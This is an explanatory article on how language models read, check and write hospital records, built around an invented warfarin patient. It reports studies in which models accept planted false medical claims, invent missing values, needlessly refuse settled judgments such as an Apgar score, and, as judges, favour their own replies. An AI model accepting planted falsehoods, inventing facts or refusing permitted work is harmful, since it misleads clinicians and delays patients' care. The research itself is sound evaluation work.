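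If the hospital has the letter, the search will probably find it, because it names the drug. The judge then has twelve entries that seem to support the claim and one that contradicts it. Probability theory shows why it shouldn't simply count them. Each new piece of evidence changes the odds that she takes warfarin:

*new odds* = *old odds* × *r*

Here *r* is how many times more likely the evidence is if she takes the drug than if she doesn't. Multiplying the odds by *r* for each piece of evidence is valid only if the pieces are independent. Suppose the odds start even, and *r* is 3 for each note and 1/50 for the letter. If the notes were twelve independent observations of what she takes today, the odds that she takes warfarin would be 3¹²/50, or more than 10,000 to 1. If they are copies of one observation, they count only once, and the odds are 3/50, a probability of about 6%.

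These numbers are invented, and a language model doesn't carry out this calculation. But a judge that gives extra weight to repetition makes the same mistake as the first calculation. Only the June note is wrong. The eleven older notes are consistent with the letter, since she did take warfarin until March.

With enough near-copies of "on warfarin", the judge might never receive the letter, because they could fill all 50 places in VeriFact's search results.

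### Rules based on dates and sources

A hospital could give the judge a rule for resolving conflicts. The table applies five possible rules to the claim that the patient takes warfarin, assuming the system has the letter.

| Rule | Verdict | When the rule fails |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the newest entry | Supported (wrong) | Somebody copies an old statement into a new note |
| Trust the medication list over the notes | Supported (wrong) | Nobody updates the list |
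| Give old medication lists less weight | Supported (wrong) if the judge relies on the June note | A recent note repeats the old list |
| Date copied text by its first appearance | Not Supported (right) | A doctor confirms the drug with the patient but reuses the old wording |
| Trust a report that a drug was stopped over entries that merely list it | Not Supported (right) | A doctor has since restarted the drug |

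*Detecting Clinical Discrepancies in Health Coaching Agents* (2026) describes a system that compares what patients tell a health-coaching program with their FHIR records. A language model weights each entry by its date and type, so a two-year-old medication list counts for less, while an allergy keeps its full weight at any age. This would rightly cast doubt on the invented patient's 2024 medication list, but it would not discount the June note, which is recent. The exception for allergies is a sensible precaution, though it also preserves mistakes. Many people whose records list a penicillin allergy turn out not to have one when tested.

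The coaching system can also draw on the patient, a source that a hospital's checker usually lacks. If she mentioned that she no longer takes warfarin, the system could flag the disagreement with her record.

Dating copied text by its first appearance works only if a program can recognise the copy. Steinkamp and colleagues looked for runs of ten matching words, so their method would miss a two-word phrase like "on warfarin" copied on its own. It would catch the June copy if the doctor had pasted the surrounding sentence too, but not if the doctor had read the old note and retyped the drug's name.

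Comparing the notes with the tables has a similar weakness. In *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (2026), a language model labels each item in a note as past, active or planned, then searches the patient's tables and marks the item as consistent or inconsistent. The labels help avoid false alarms, because a drug the patient took years ago shouldn't appear in the tables for the current stay. But the model would presumably label the June entry for warfarin as active, find warfarin on the medication list and mark the two as consistent. Their agreement is weak evidence that the entry is correct if both come from the same prescription.

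Notes and tables often don't match even when neither is wrong. *Characterizing Treatment-Context Medication Evidence Across Clinic Notes and Structured EHR Medication History* (Jiang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compared 27,552 medication entries from clinic notes with the structured medication history, and 16.71% had an exact match at the same visit. The other 83% are not all errors, because the two sources may use different names for a drug or record a change at different times. A checker that required an exact match would therefore raise too many alarms for doctors to investigate.

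Even without the letter, the system could also look for evidence that ought to exist if the claim were true. People on warfarin need regular blood tests, called INR tests, which measure how slowly their blood clots. If the patient's last INR test was in February, the gap is a reason to doubt the June note, and so is a lack of pharmacy refills since then. Neither gap proves that she stopped taking warfarin, since she might be getting her tests and tablets elsewhere, but either would be a good reason to ask her.

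### Facts with the wrong date

Rules based on dates also need the dates to be right. Zhang, Ishfaq and colleagues (2026), in *CliniCIRCA*, built a system that turns a hospital discharge summary into a timeline. They tested it on 52 summaries from MIMIC-III, all for patients with at least one psychiatric diagnosis. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro split the summaries into 15,891 events and gave each event one of four labels:

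- exact, if the text of the event includes a date
- approximate, if the date follows from the admission, the discharge or the patient's birth
- before admission, with no date, for medical history and other standing facts
- indeterminate, if nothing in the summary settles the timing.

A newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged the results. Human reviewers, guided by clinicians, also checked every event. The reviewers found 608 timing errors and the judge found 602, but they often flagged different events. In 175 of the reviewers' errors, the system had put a date on something that belonged under "before admission". Of these, 151 were medicines that patients took before they came to hospital and 24 were demographic facts. The judge missed 169 of these 175 errors, but the published counts imply that it missed only about 40 of the reviewers' other 433 timing errors.

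The system typically dated a patient's home medicines to the day of admission. This is partly convention, since a patient who takes a drug at home is presumably still taking it on the day she arrives. It becomes dangerous when the list is out of date. If the invented patient went into hospital in August and a doctor copied her old medication list into the discharge summary, the timeline could show her taking warfarin in August. Under a rule that favors the newest entry, this would be one more reason to disregard the letter from March.

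The judge was unreliable in the opposite direction when it checked narrative summaries written from the corrected timelines, flagging 262 errors, of which human reviewers upheld only 39. CliniCIRCA also handles one discharge summary at a time, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, so it cannot resolve a conflict between two documents.

### What models do with planted errors

Researchers can plant false statements to measure how readily models accept them. Omar, Sorin and colleagues did this in *Mapping the susceptibility of large language models to medical misinformation* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, February 2026). *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* reports that the study used 3.4 million prompts and 20 models, but *Can Medical AI Lie?*, an announcement from the lead researchers' institution, Mount Sinai, reports more than a million prompts and nine models.

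The researchers used three kinds of text: real discharge summaries from MIMIC, each with one fabricated recommendation added; common health myths from Reddit; and 300 short clinical scenarios that physicians wrote and validated. They presented each case in neutral wording and in versions with faulty arguments, such as appeals to authority, popularity or emotion. Several models accepted the false advice in one discharge summary that patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus should drink cold milk.

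Digital Health Insights reports that the models accepted the false information 32% of the time overall. The rate was 47% for the discharge notes and 9% for the Reddit text. Larger models tended to do better, with exceptions. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports that the models were generally more likely to notice a problem when the false information came with a faulty argument than when it was worded neutrally. This is a problem for hospital notes, where a false statement usually comes without an argument.

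Eyal Klang, one of the study's leaders, concludes that for these models, how a claim is written matters more than whether it is correct. The gap between 47% and 9% doesn't quite establish this, because the false claims also differed. The text that models learn from contains many debunkings of common myths but none of a newly fabricated recommendation. A cleaner comparison would put the same false claim in both a discharge note and a Reddit post.

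An earlier experiment by the same group tested whether a warning helps. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, wrote 300 short cases, each containing one invented laboratory test, physical sign or disease. Models repeated or elaborated on the invented detail in about 66% of their answers, and in about 44% when the prompt included an instruction meant to prevent this. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, later ran a similar test on GPT-5. It accepted the invented detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for the older GPT-4o. With a preventive instruction, GPT-5's rate fell to 7.67%. GPT-5 could evidently detect most of the inventions but often accepted them without the instruction.

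*MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The study took multiple-choice medical questions and added one false claim in favour of a wrong answer. Average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. Of the answers that had been correct, 51.5% became wrong, rising to 69.5% when the false claim appeared to come from an authority such as a guideline or discharge note. The study sampled one of three kinds of source for each question, so it is better evidence than the Reddit comparison that an authoritative source makes a claim more persuasive.

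At their higher reasoning settings, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored similarly on the original questions (81.3% and 83.5%), but after the claim was added, GPT-5.4 abandoned 36.1% of its correct answers and Gemini abandoned 65.0%. Some of these changes may have been reasonable, because clinicians and researchers who reviewed a sample of the questions judged that the official answer was still correct with the claim added in only 84.3% of them.

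The models did much better when the prompt also contained a true statement supporting the right answer. Even with a false claim for every wrong answer, they abandoned only 18.7% of their correct answers, and the stronger commercial models abandoned fewer than 10%. This suggests that giving the judge the invented patient's letter would help a lot. However, the models in this test could use their medical knowledge to decide which claim to believe, and each claim appeared only once.

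Medical knowledge is enough to reject cold milk as a treatment for bleeding, but not to determine whether a particular woman takes warfarin. If she has atrial fibrillation, a false entry saying she takes it looks more plausible, because warfarin is a standard drug for that condition. Instructing a model to be suspicious of unfamiliar tests or diseases wouldn't help, because nothing in the entry is unfamiliar. So the acceptance rates from these experiments probably understate the risk from false entries that make medical sense.

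Finding errors is difficult even for a model prompted to look for them. *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill, 2026) tested models on notes that each contained one planted medical error or none. On real notes from University of Washington hospitals, GPT-5 correctly decided whether there was an error 57.6% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 71.9% with the same prompt. GPT-5's score rose to 72.9% after a program rewrote its prompt using feedback from exam-style cases. Two doctors scored 76.0% and 77.2%. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

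### How a generated error becomes evidence

A false entry can spread further once models write notes as well as read them. For the invented patient, it could happen like this.

1. A model reads the June note and drafts a discharge summary with the sentence "She takes warfarin for atrial fibrillation."
2. The checker finds the June note and returns Supported. A doctor signs the summary, and it enters the record with a new date and the doctor's name.
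3. At her next visit, a model searches the record and finds both documents. They have different authors and different wording, so they look like independent confirmation.
4. The model writes another summary that repeats the claim, and the next search has a third source.

People already spread errors by copying and pasting, including the outdated statements that Grattan and colleagues found in trainee doctors' notes. A program can sometimes trace pasted text by searching for matching runs of words, but this search will miss many of a model's copies because a model usually rewords what it reads.

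*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026) tested one round of this process on 300 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III, focusing on a subtle kind of error. For example, a doctor might mention that a cancer is unlikely to have returned only because the patient keeps asking about it, and a model might then report the cancer's return as a diagnosis that the doctors are seriously considering.

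For each test, the researchers chose a diagnosis that seemed to be absent from the patient's record. The model Qwen3.8-27B reworded one passage of a note, then made a second version that mentioned the diagnosis as a possibility. Another model wrote the hospital course from each version of the record. The researchers counted the error as carried forward if the diagnosis appeared in the hospital course from the second version but not in the one from the first. They tested related diagnoses, which often accompany the patient's main illness, and unrelated ones, which rarely do.

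| Model writing the summary | Related diagnosis carried forward (%) | Unrelated diagnosis carried forward (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 31.2 | 23.9 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 24.6 | 16.1 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10.2 | 6.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 9.7 | 7.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 6.2 | 6.5 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 5.8 | 2.5 |

The two models that carried forward the most errors also wrote the most accurate summaries of the original records, according to a model judge. A likely reason is that they picked up more of what was in the notes, true or false. If so, stronger models won't necessarily solve the problem. All six are open models, and none is among the strongest available.

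The models almost always presented the planted diagnosis as possible rather than confirmed. They were following instructions to write only what the notes supported and to preserve any uncertainty. A claim-by-claim check against the altered record should therefore pass these sentences. General quality scores didn't reveal the errors either. Of 70 comparisons between summaries of the altered and unaltered records, only two showed a clear difference, and both were small.

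A clinician then reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and agreed with the model judge on 22, but considered only 14 of the 24 planted diagnoses to be unsupported. The researchers had searched the records for each diagnosis by its billing title and a list of synonyms, which can miss other names and abbreviations. Seven of the 14 unsupported diagnoses reached the summary, and the clinician thought five of those would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. The researchers had chosen equal numbers of pairs with and without a carried-over diagnosis, so seven out of 14 is not an estimate of how often unsupported diagnoses reach summaries.

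Liu and colleagues also tested what happens when model-written summaries accumulate in a record without planted errors. When these summaries made up half of the text, the next model's hospital course scored 0.37 to 0.47 points lower for accuracy, on a scale from 1 to 5, than when the added text was copied from human notes. The loss was modest, and it was smaller when less text was added. Having a model reword the copied human text barely changed the results, so the problem was the summaries' content rather than their style. With the model-written summaries in the record, the next model also wrote longer texts with more claims that were missing from the doctor's version, though some of those claims may have been true details that the doctor had left out.

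This experiment shows that the process can happen, but it used artificial text and covered only one round. MIMIC-III dates from before hospitals used language models, so it contains no generated notes. Nobody seems to have measured how often a model's error enters a live record and reappears in a later summary.

*AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) simulated a different kind of feedback over several rounds. The first models learned to write clinical notes from real ones, and each later generation learned only from its predecessor's notes. The text became less varied, rare diseases disappeared from it, and the models expressed false confidence. This design is harsher than real training, which would normally include some human-written notes. The study also concerns what models learn in general, whereas the warfarin error can spread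 without retraining, when another model reads the patient's record.

Hospitals could interrupt the process by labeling generated text and linking each sentence to the entry it came from. A checker could then follow the link from the signed discharge summary to the June note and count the two as one source. The label would have to remain after the doctor edits the text, and the checker would need to distinguish sentences the doctor left in place from those the doctor confirmed with the patient.

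## Whether models recognise that information is missing

Tracing a claim to its source helps only if the evidence that would correct it is in the record. If the invented patient's hospital never received the letter about her bleed, the safest thing a model can do is abstain, which means saying that the available information is not enough to answer. To do that, it has to recognise that information is missing.

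*ClinTraceBench* (Wang, Zhao and Zhao, 2026) tested four models on 1,500 questions whose right answer is always "insufficient information". The source was structured data from MIMIC-IV patients with diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney disease or coronary artery disease. A language model turned each patient's visits into a conversation between patient and clinician, and 385 of these conversations passed the researchers' checks. The questions are about laboratory results and medicines that were in the patient's data but not in the conversation, such as a potassium value on a particular date. "Insufficient information" is therefore the right answer about the conversation, but it does not mean that nobody measured the patient's potassium.

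The table compares the models' abstention rates on these questions with their accuracy on 1,500 other questions that asked for laboratory values the conversation did include. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Abstained, last visit only | Abstained, full history | Correct values, last visit only | Correct values, full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.4 | 90.7 | 12.7 | 81.2 |
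| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.6 | 74.7 | 12.0 | 84.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88.3 | 70.1 | 16.0 | 80.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.5 | 69.8 | 14.8 | 78.1 |

With the full history, every model found far more of the values that were present, but also answered more often when the value was missing. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose 72 percentage points for present values and fell 18 points for missing ones.

A likely reason is that gaps are harder to detect in a longer text. When a model is given only the last visit, it can easily identify a potassium test from two years earlier as outside that record. When it is given the full history, which includes potassium values from neighbouring visits, it has to detect that one date has none. A high abstention rate also requires no skill, since a program that always answered "insufficient information" would score 100%.

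Wang and colleagues examined 307 full-history answers that their scoring program had counted as failures to abstain. About a third were abstentions worded in ways the program did not recognise. Of the rest, about 54% gave a specific, invented value, and nearly all the others were a bare yes or no. More lenient scoring narrowed the gap in abstention rates between the last visit and the full history, but the models still abstained more often with the last visit (93.0% against 83.8%, averaged over the four models).

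The generated conversations lack much of the ambiguity and repetition of real notes, so these rates may not apply to hospital records. The four models are also weaker than the best available in late 2026.

### Shorter versions of the history

Wang and colleagues also tested five ways of shortening or reorganising the history. Ordinary retrieval gave the model the five visits closest in meaning to the question. A timeline listed the events of each visit in a table. A summary reduced the history to about 500 tokens. The other two were memory systems for AI agents: Mem0, which extracts separate facts and retrieves five of them, and A-Mem, which stores short notes like index cards. The table gives averages for the four models, in per cent.

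| What the model received | Correct laboratory values | Abstained, strict scoring | Abstained, lenient scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last visit | 13.9 | 92.4 | 93.0 |
| Summary | 35.6 | 81.4 | 88.0 |
| A-Mem notes | 45.6 | 82.5 | 84.1 |
| Mem0 facts | 50.7 | 82.3 | 84.2 |
| Five retrieved visits | 77.6 | 79.8 | 83.2 |
| Full history | 81.1 | 76.3 | 83.8 |
| Timeline | 90.4 | 53.5 | 79.1 |

The versions that preserved more values generally also led to more false answers. The timeline looks worst under strict scoring, mainly because the models wrote replies such as "no sodium value was reported on that date", which the strict scoring program did not accept.

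A shortened history can also lead a model to deny something that was in the original. In a smaller test, the researchers inserted sentences in which a physician attributed a finding, such as a raised creatinine, to a diagnosis, and then had the program build the summary, the Mem0 facts or the A-Mem notes. The models recognised at most one of the 19 attributions. Shortening usually kept the laboratory value but lost its link to the diagnosis. A summary of the invented patient's record could similarly mention the warfarin and the bleed but omit that doctors stopped the warfarin because of the bleed.

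When the researchers inserted the sentences after the program had built its shortened version, the models almost always answered "no". A letter that arrives after a system has prepared its summary would cause the same error until the system rebuilds the summary.

Two other studies used MedLoCoMo, a set of generated conversations also based on MIMIC-IV. Some of its questions assume something that never happened. One about the invented patient might be "Why did her doctors restart warfarin in June?" In *MedLoCoMo* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B was the best at rejecting these questions, but its accuracy on answerable questions fell sharply when the evidence was spread over several admissions. Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?*, found that doing well on answerable questions did not guarantee rejecting those with false assumptions. A hospital therefore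 has to test both abilities.

### Questions that a real report does not answer

*Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (Sinha and McDonald, 2026) tested thirteen models on 614 questions about real radiology reports from MIMIC-III. The models had to copy the answer from the report or mark the question as unanswerable. Physicians had written the questions from the referral, without seeing the report, so the 154 questions that had no answer in it were not made unanswerable on purpose.

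The models answered between 11.7% and 26.0% of the unanswerable questions and declined between 5.7% and 20.2% of the answerable ones. Claude Opus 5 declined the fewest answerable questions (5.7%) but answered 16.2% of the unanswerable ones. Models with similar overall accuracy can differ in how often they answer unanswerable questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and LLaMA 4 Maverick had almost the same F1 score (0.717 and 0.710), but Maverick answered nearly twice as many of these questions.

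Sinha and McDonald then added a worked example of an unanswerable question to the prompt. The question was about gallbladder stones, but the report described a bile duct stone in a patient whose gallbladder had been removed. With this example, 12 of the 13 models answered less often. Together they withdrew 272 answers to answerable questions, about three-quarters of which had been largely correct. They also gave a net 55 fewer false answers, with one model accounting for most of the reduction. The example seems to have made the models more cautious in general rather than better at recognising missing information.

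A vote among the models worked better. Keeping a model's answer only when enough of the other 12 models also answered lowered the false-answer rate by four percentage points, with no detectable change in F1. Everyday use would be expensive because a hospital would have to run several models on each question.

### Exam questions and conversations with parts removed

Other researchers have removed information from exam questions or conversations about health, which lets them control exactly what is missing. However, these questions and conversations are not patient records, and the models have nothing to search.

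*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 conversations. Model judges decided whether each reply acknowledged the gap, expressed uncertainty or asked a question, as a good reply would. The table gives the percentage of replies they considered overconfident.

| Model | GPT-5.5 as judge | Judges from the three other companies |
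|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14 | 30 |
| Grok 4.3 | 16 | 21 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28 | 33 |

GPT-5.5 came second when it judged itself and third, close to last, when other companies' models judged it. The difference is partly because GPT-5.5 judged every model more leniently than the other judges did. After Afrasyab adjusted for this leniency, GPT-5.5 still favoured its own replies by about 10 percentage points, though 50 conversations are too few to be sure of an effect for one model.

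All four judges may have been too generous. On a sample of 50 replies, they approved between 66% and 84%, while two independent clinicians approved 52% and 70%. Even when all four approved a reply, the stricter clinician rejected about one in four. Some of the shortened messages were also poor tests of clinical caution. Of 33 that Afrasyab examined, 14 could still be answered, and seven were requests for things like rewriting a text.

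Claude Opus 4.8 did best in these conversations but worst on altered exam questions. Afrasyab took 300 questions and either replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers is correct" or removed the description of the patient and offered "There is not enough information" as an option. Claude still chose a specific medical answer for 15.7% of the questions with the correct option replaced and 22.3% of those without a patient description, compared with 7.7% to 14.3% and 8.7% to 17.7% for the other three models. Claude had answered 95.3% of the original questions correctly, so lack of medical knowledge is an unlikely explanation. A few exam questions make sense without a patient description, so some of the specific answers to those questions may have been reasonable.

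The label on the abstention option can also distort the results. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct option in 500 exam questions with "insufficient information". GPT-5 chose it only 19.2% of the time. But the text of each question was unchanged, so it could be reasonable to conclude that the information was sufficient and the answer options were wrong.

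Models abstain much more often when the prompt mentions that possibility. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) tested GPT-6 Sol without warning it that some questions might be unanswerable. The model got 94.6% of the answerable questions right but chose "I don't know or cannot answer" for only 8.6% of the 162 where that was correct, many of them about an organ that does not exist. In earlier tests of the older GPT-4o, a warning in the prompt raised this rate from 3.7% to about half. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) also found that offering an explicit option to abstain increased safe abstention far more than altering the question did.

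### When the known facts are enough

Abstaining whenever something is missing would also be a mistake, because the missing fact may not affect the decision. Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026), in *ClinDet-Bench*, tested this with 94 invented cases and 16 scores that doctors use to make decisions. A score gives points for certain findings, and the decision depends on whether the total reaches a threshold *T*. If some findings are missing, the known ones still determine the lowest and highest possible totals, *S*min and *S*max. The decision is settled if

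*S*min ≥ *T* or *S*max < *T*

One example is CHADS₂, an older score for stroke risk in atrial fibrillation. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of at least 75, and two points for an earlier stroke or brief interruption of blood flow to the brain. A total of 2 or more means high risk. The invented patient is 71, so her age adds no points.

| What else her record contains | Possible total | High risk? |
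|---|---|---|
| None of the other findings | 0–5 | Cannot be determined |
| An earlier stroke | 2–5 | Yes, whatever the missing findings are |
| No stroke, heart failure or diabetes, but nothing about blood pressure | 0–1 | No, whatever her blood pressure is |

Watanabe and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, each only on scores it could explain correctly. When told to think step by step, the models were right in 96% to 100% of cases with complete information. When information was missing, they were right in 79% to 100% of cases where the known facts still settled the decision, but in only 36% to 73% of cases where those facts did not settle it.

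A physician analysed 125 errors and found that in 102 of them (81.6%), the model had filled in plausible values for the missing facts. In one case, a man had pancreatitis, which counts as severe if at least three of eight criteria apply. Four were known and did not apply, and the other four were missing. Gemini 3 Pro noticed this and worked out that three of the missing four would have to be abnormal for the disease to be severe. It considered this unlikely and concluded, without the missing values, that the criterion for severe disease was not met.

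In another 18 errors (14.4%), the model treated the missing information as decisive when it was not. Most of these were needless refusals, and some were overly severe conclusions. GPT-5.2 refused to judge whether a newborn's Apgar score, a quick check of the baby's condition, was normal because nobody had described the muscle tone, even though the other items already added up to seven points, enough for a normal score. In a hospital, such refusals can delay treatment or lead to unnecessary tests.

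Stronger warnings against mistakes reduced guessing but often increased refusals. Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 60% to 77% on the undecidable cases but fell from 100% to 93% on the settled ones. Llama 4 Maverick improved from 73% to 86% on the undecidable cases but fell from 81% to 62% on the settled ones. For scores with fixed rules, a hospital could avoid this trade-off by having an ordinary program calculate the range. The model would then only have to find the facts and mark any that were missing.

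### Deciding, asking and deferring

Correctly abstaining does not settle what should happen next. If a system cannot tell whether the invented patient takes warfarin, it might search another hospital's records, suggest asking her, or pass the question to a doctor. If the only choice is whether to abstain, all of these count as the same outcome.

Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, gave models three choices: make a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or hand the case to a clinician. They took 50 synthetic cases and revealed 25%, 50%, 75% and then all of the evidence in each, which made 200 situations. The models were not told how much evidence was still hidden. In 137 of the 200 situations, Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra did not all choose the same action.

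Qwen requested more evidence most often. It did so in half of the cases where it already had all the evidence, compared with 6% for Gemini and 2% for GPT. Such requests make more sense in practice, where a doctor can usually order another test, than in the experiment, where no more evidence was available.

Asking for a fact of its choice did not clearly help Qwen make better diagnoses. It made a diagnosis 67.6% of the time after receiving that fact and 57.1% of the time after receiving a random one, but its diagnoses were no more accurate (64.8% correct against 66.7%). The chosen facts may have made the model more confident but not more accurate.

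When Qwen could only decide or abstain, it made 32 wrong diagnoses and 105 correct ones. With three options, it avoided 14 of the wrong diagnoses, either by correcting them or by handing over the case, but it no longer made 43 of the correct ones. Some of those 43 handovers and requests may have been sensible, since nobody had established the best action for each case. With three options, a hospital can at least see whether a model asks for information too often or hands over too many cases, and adjust each separately.

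### Reporting what the system searched

Since models cannot reliably recognise gaps, the software around them should show doctors where gaps could be. Afrasyab also recommends safeguards that detect missing information instead of relying on the model to mention it. The simplest safeguard is to state which sources and dates the system searched, because a doctor may otherwise read "not found" as "did not happen".

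Suppose a doctor asks whether the invented patient has ever had a gastrointestinal bleed. Four situations could produce the answer "no bleed found".

| Situation | A more useful answer |
|---|---|
| A note rules out a bleed | "A note of 3 February 2026 records no history of bleeding." |
| The search found nothing | "No mention of a bleed in this hospital's typed notes, January 2024 to June 2026." |
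| The system did not search everything | "Scanned documents and other hospitals' records not searched." |
| The search failed | "Notes unavailable. Search not completed." |

The scope of the search also determines how much an empty result should reassure the doctor. Let *s* be the probability that the search would find evidence of a bleed if the patient had had one. An empty result then multiplies the odds of a bleed by 1 − *s*.

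Suppose the doctor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the patient has had a bleed. If the search covers several hospitals and *s* is 0.9, an empty result lowers that chance to about 1%. If it covers only one hospital and *s* is 0.3, an empty result lowers it only to about 7%. These numbers are invented, and a hospital would rarely know *s* exactly, but a doctor who knows which records the search covered can estimate it roughly.

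ChatEHR's prompt already tells the model to mention that missing information may be outside the selected time range. Stating the actual dates and sources searched would be more helpful. The program should take these from its own search log, because a model could get them wrong as easily as any other fact. The log should also record failed searches and the codes used in database queries.

The statement should accompany positive answers too. Suppose the doctor asks whether the invented patient takes warfarin, and the system finds only the June note. If it answered "Warfarin listed in a note of June 2026; other hospitals' records not searched", the doctor would still have a reason to ask the patient.

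## Doctors as the last check on generated summaries

A warning that the system did not search other hospitals' records helps only if a doctor acts on it. Hospitals also rely on doctors to check the summaries, so a doctor reads, corrects and signs each draft the model writes. Unlike any program that compares text with the record, the doctor can talk to the patient. If the invented patient mentions that she no longer takes warfarin, her doctor can delete a sentence that every automatic check has passed.

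But doctors often review drafts in a hurry and may trust fluent text too much. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's suggestions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) that this bias can lead people to follow wrong advice or to overlook something because the system didn't prompt them. The invented patient's doctor might renew her warfarin because the draft lists it, or prescribe a full dose of its replacement because the draft doesn't mention her eGFR of 28.

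### Less editing and more errors

*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) tested an early Epic tool on 100 general medicine admissions at NYU Langone, a New York health system. The admissions were from December 2023 and each lasted four to eight days. The tool used GPT-3.5 to summarise each long note and GPT-4 to combine the results into daily summaries and lists of changes since the day before. It then drafted the hospital course from these.

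Ten residents (doctors in training) edited both the generated version and the hospital clinicians' version for each patient. They did not know which was which, though they may sometimes have guessed. They had 10 minutes to read the record and 3 minutes to improve each version. The table shows how much they changed on average.

| Measure | Generated version | Clinicians' version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the text edited (%) | 31.5 | 44.8 |
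| Characters added | 197 | 359 |
| Characters removed | 396 | 422 |
| Estimated change in meaning (%) | 2.4 | 4.9 |

Eight attending physicians, the senior doctors who supervise residents, then compared the edited versions. Two judged each pair, which gave 200 comparisons. On confabulations (false or invented statements), they saw no difference in 129 comparisons, preferred the clinicians' version in 52 and the generated one in 19. In 43 of the 52, they considered the clinicians' version only slightly better.

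The attendings also found the generated versions more complete. On a scale from −10 to 10, where positive numbers favour the generated version, the average was 3.00 for completeness and −0.98 for confabulations. The total score, which also included conciseness and cohesion, did not differ significantly between versions. A hospital that looked only at the total would miss both the gain in completeness and the loss of accuracy.

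The attendings attributed many of the confabulations to awkward wording and events in the wrong order. The order was often wrong because the tool wrote summaries of summaries to fit the short context windows of the models of the time. Newer models make this step unnecessary. Small and colleagues did not assess whether any of the errors could have harmed a patient.

In *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* (Becker's Hospital Review), William Small, the study's lead author, warns that a model can convince clinicians that its text is correct. That may have happened here, but the results could also have a simpler explanation, which is that the generated drafts started with more errors. If the generated drafts had ten errors and the clinicians' versions had five, residents who caught 60% of the errors in each would leave four in the generated drafts and two in the others, even if they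 trusted both equally.

The attendings saw only the edited versions, so the study does not show how many errors the residents caught. The low edit rate doesn't show this either, because residents might change little in a draft that only looks good. The time limits probably made their review worse than it would be in practice, as Small and colleagues acknowledge. A doctor who has treated a patient for a week also knows things that a reviewer can't learn from 10 minutes with the record.

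### What self-reported harm can detect

At Stanford, the doctors who reviewed the drafts were using them in their own work. The study appeared in *JAMA Network Open* on 8 May 2026. Stanford (2026) announced that the summaries were safe and that doctors who used the tool had lower burnout scores. The figures here come from TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*.

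Every night for ten weeks, a workflow called MedAgentBrief used Gemini 2.5 Pro to draft a hospital course for each patient on the unit. It started from the admission history and the latest note, revised the draft against the notes in date order, and added citations. Eleven attending physicians received the drafts by email, were free to ignore them, and used them in 57% of 384 discharges.

The main outcome in the researchers' conference abstract, *MedAgentBrief*, was the potential for harm reported by the physicians. They gave feedback on 100 summaries and rated about 88% of the unedited drafts as having no potential for harm. They rated one as likely to cause moderate harm, but two independent investigators decided it posed no risk. The physicians noted omissions in 25% of the summaries, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%.

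These ratings are useful because the physicians knew their patients. They could recognise that a plan was out of date even if the record still contained it, which a checker like VeriFact could not. But the ratings include only the errors that somebody noticed:

*reported rate* = *actual rate* × *share noticed*

If 10% of the drafts contained a harmful error and the physicians noticed 30% of those errors, they would report harm in only 3% of the drafts. The Stanford figures do not show what share of harmful errors the physicians noticed.

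The omissions the physicians reported were mostly of three kinds: discharge plans for stable chronic conditions, uncertainty about the diagnosis, and details that the draft mentioned but did not emphasise enough. A doctor who has been treating the patient would know about all of these. The study describes the omissions as "identifiable during physician review", but this was bound to be true, because the physicians could report only the omissions they had identified.

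Suppose the invented patient had been in the pilot and her doctor did not know about the letter from the other hospital. If a draft summary listed warfarin, the doctor could in good faith rate the draft as harmless. The harm might come weeks later, when another doctor relied on the summary, and it would never appear in the ratings.

*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) offers some independent support for the low harm ratings. Reviewers compared finished summaries of 100 hospital stays at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The trade publication Healthcare Innovation reports that the model's summaries were more likely than the physicians' to contain errors and were less comprehensive, but that their overall potential for harm was low. With a sample of 100, the true rate of dangerous errors could be as high as about 3% even if reviewers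 found none.

The Stanford physicians often overestimated how much time the tool saved. More than 65% thought it saved time, and nearly a third estimated that it saved more than 15 minutes per summary. The measured saving averaged 2.9 minutes and was not statistically significant. If doctors can misjudge their own time by this much, a hospital should not rely on their impressions alone to measure harm. Automatic monitoring like ChatEHR's does not require a doctor to notice an error, although it also makes mistakes.

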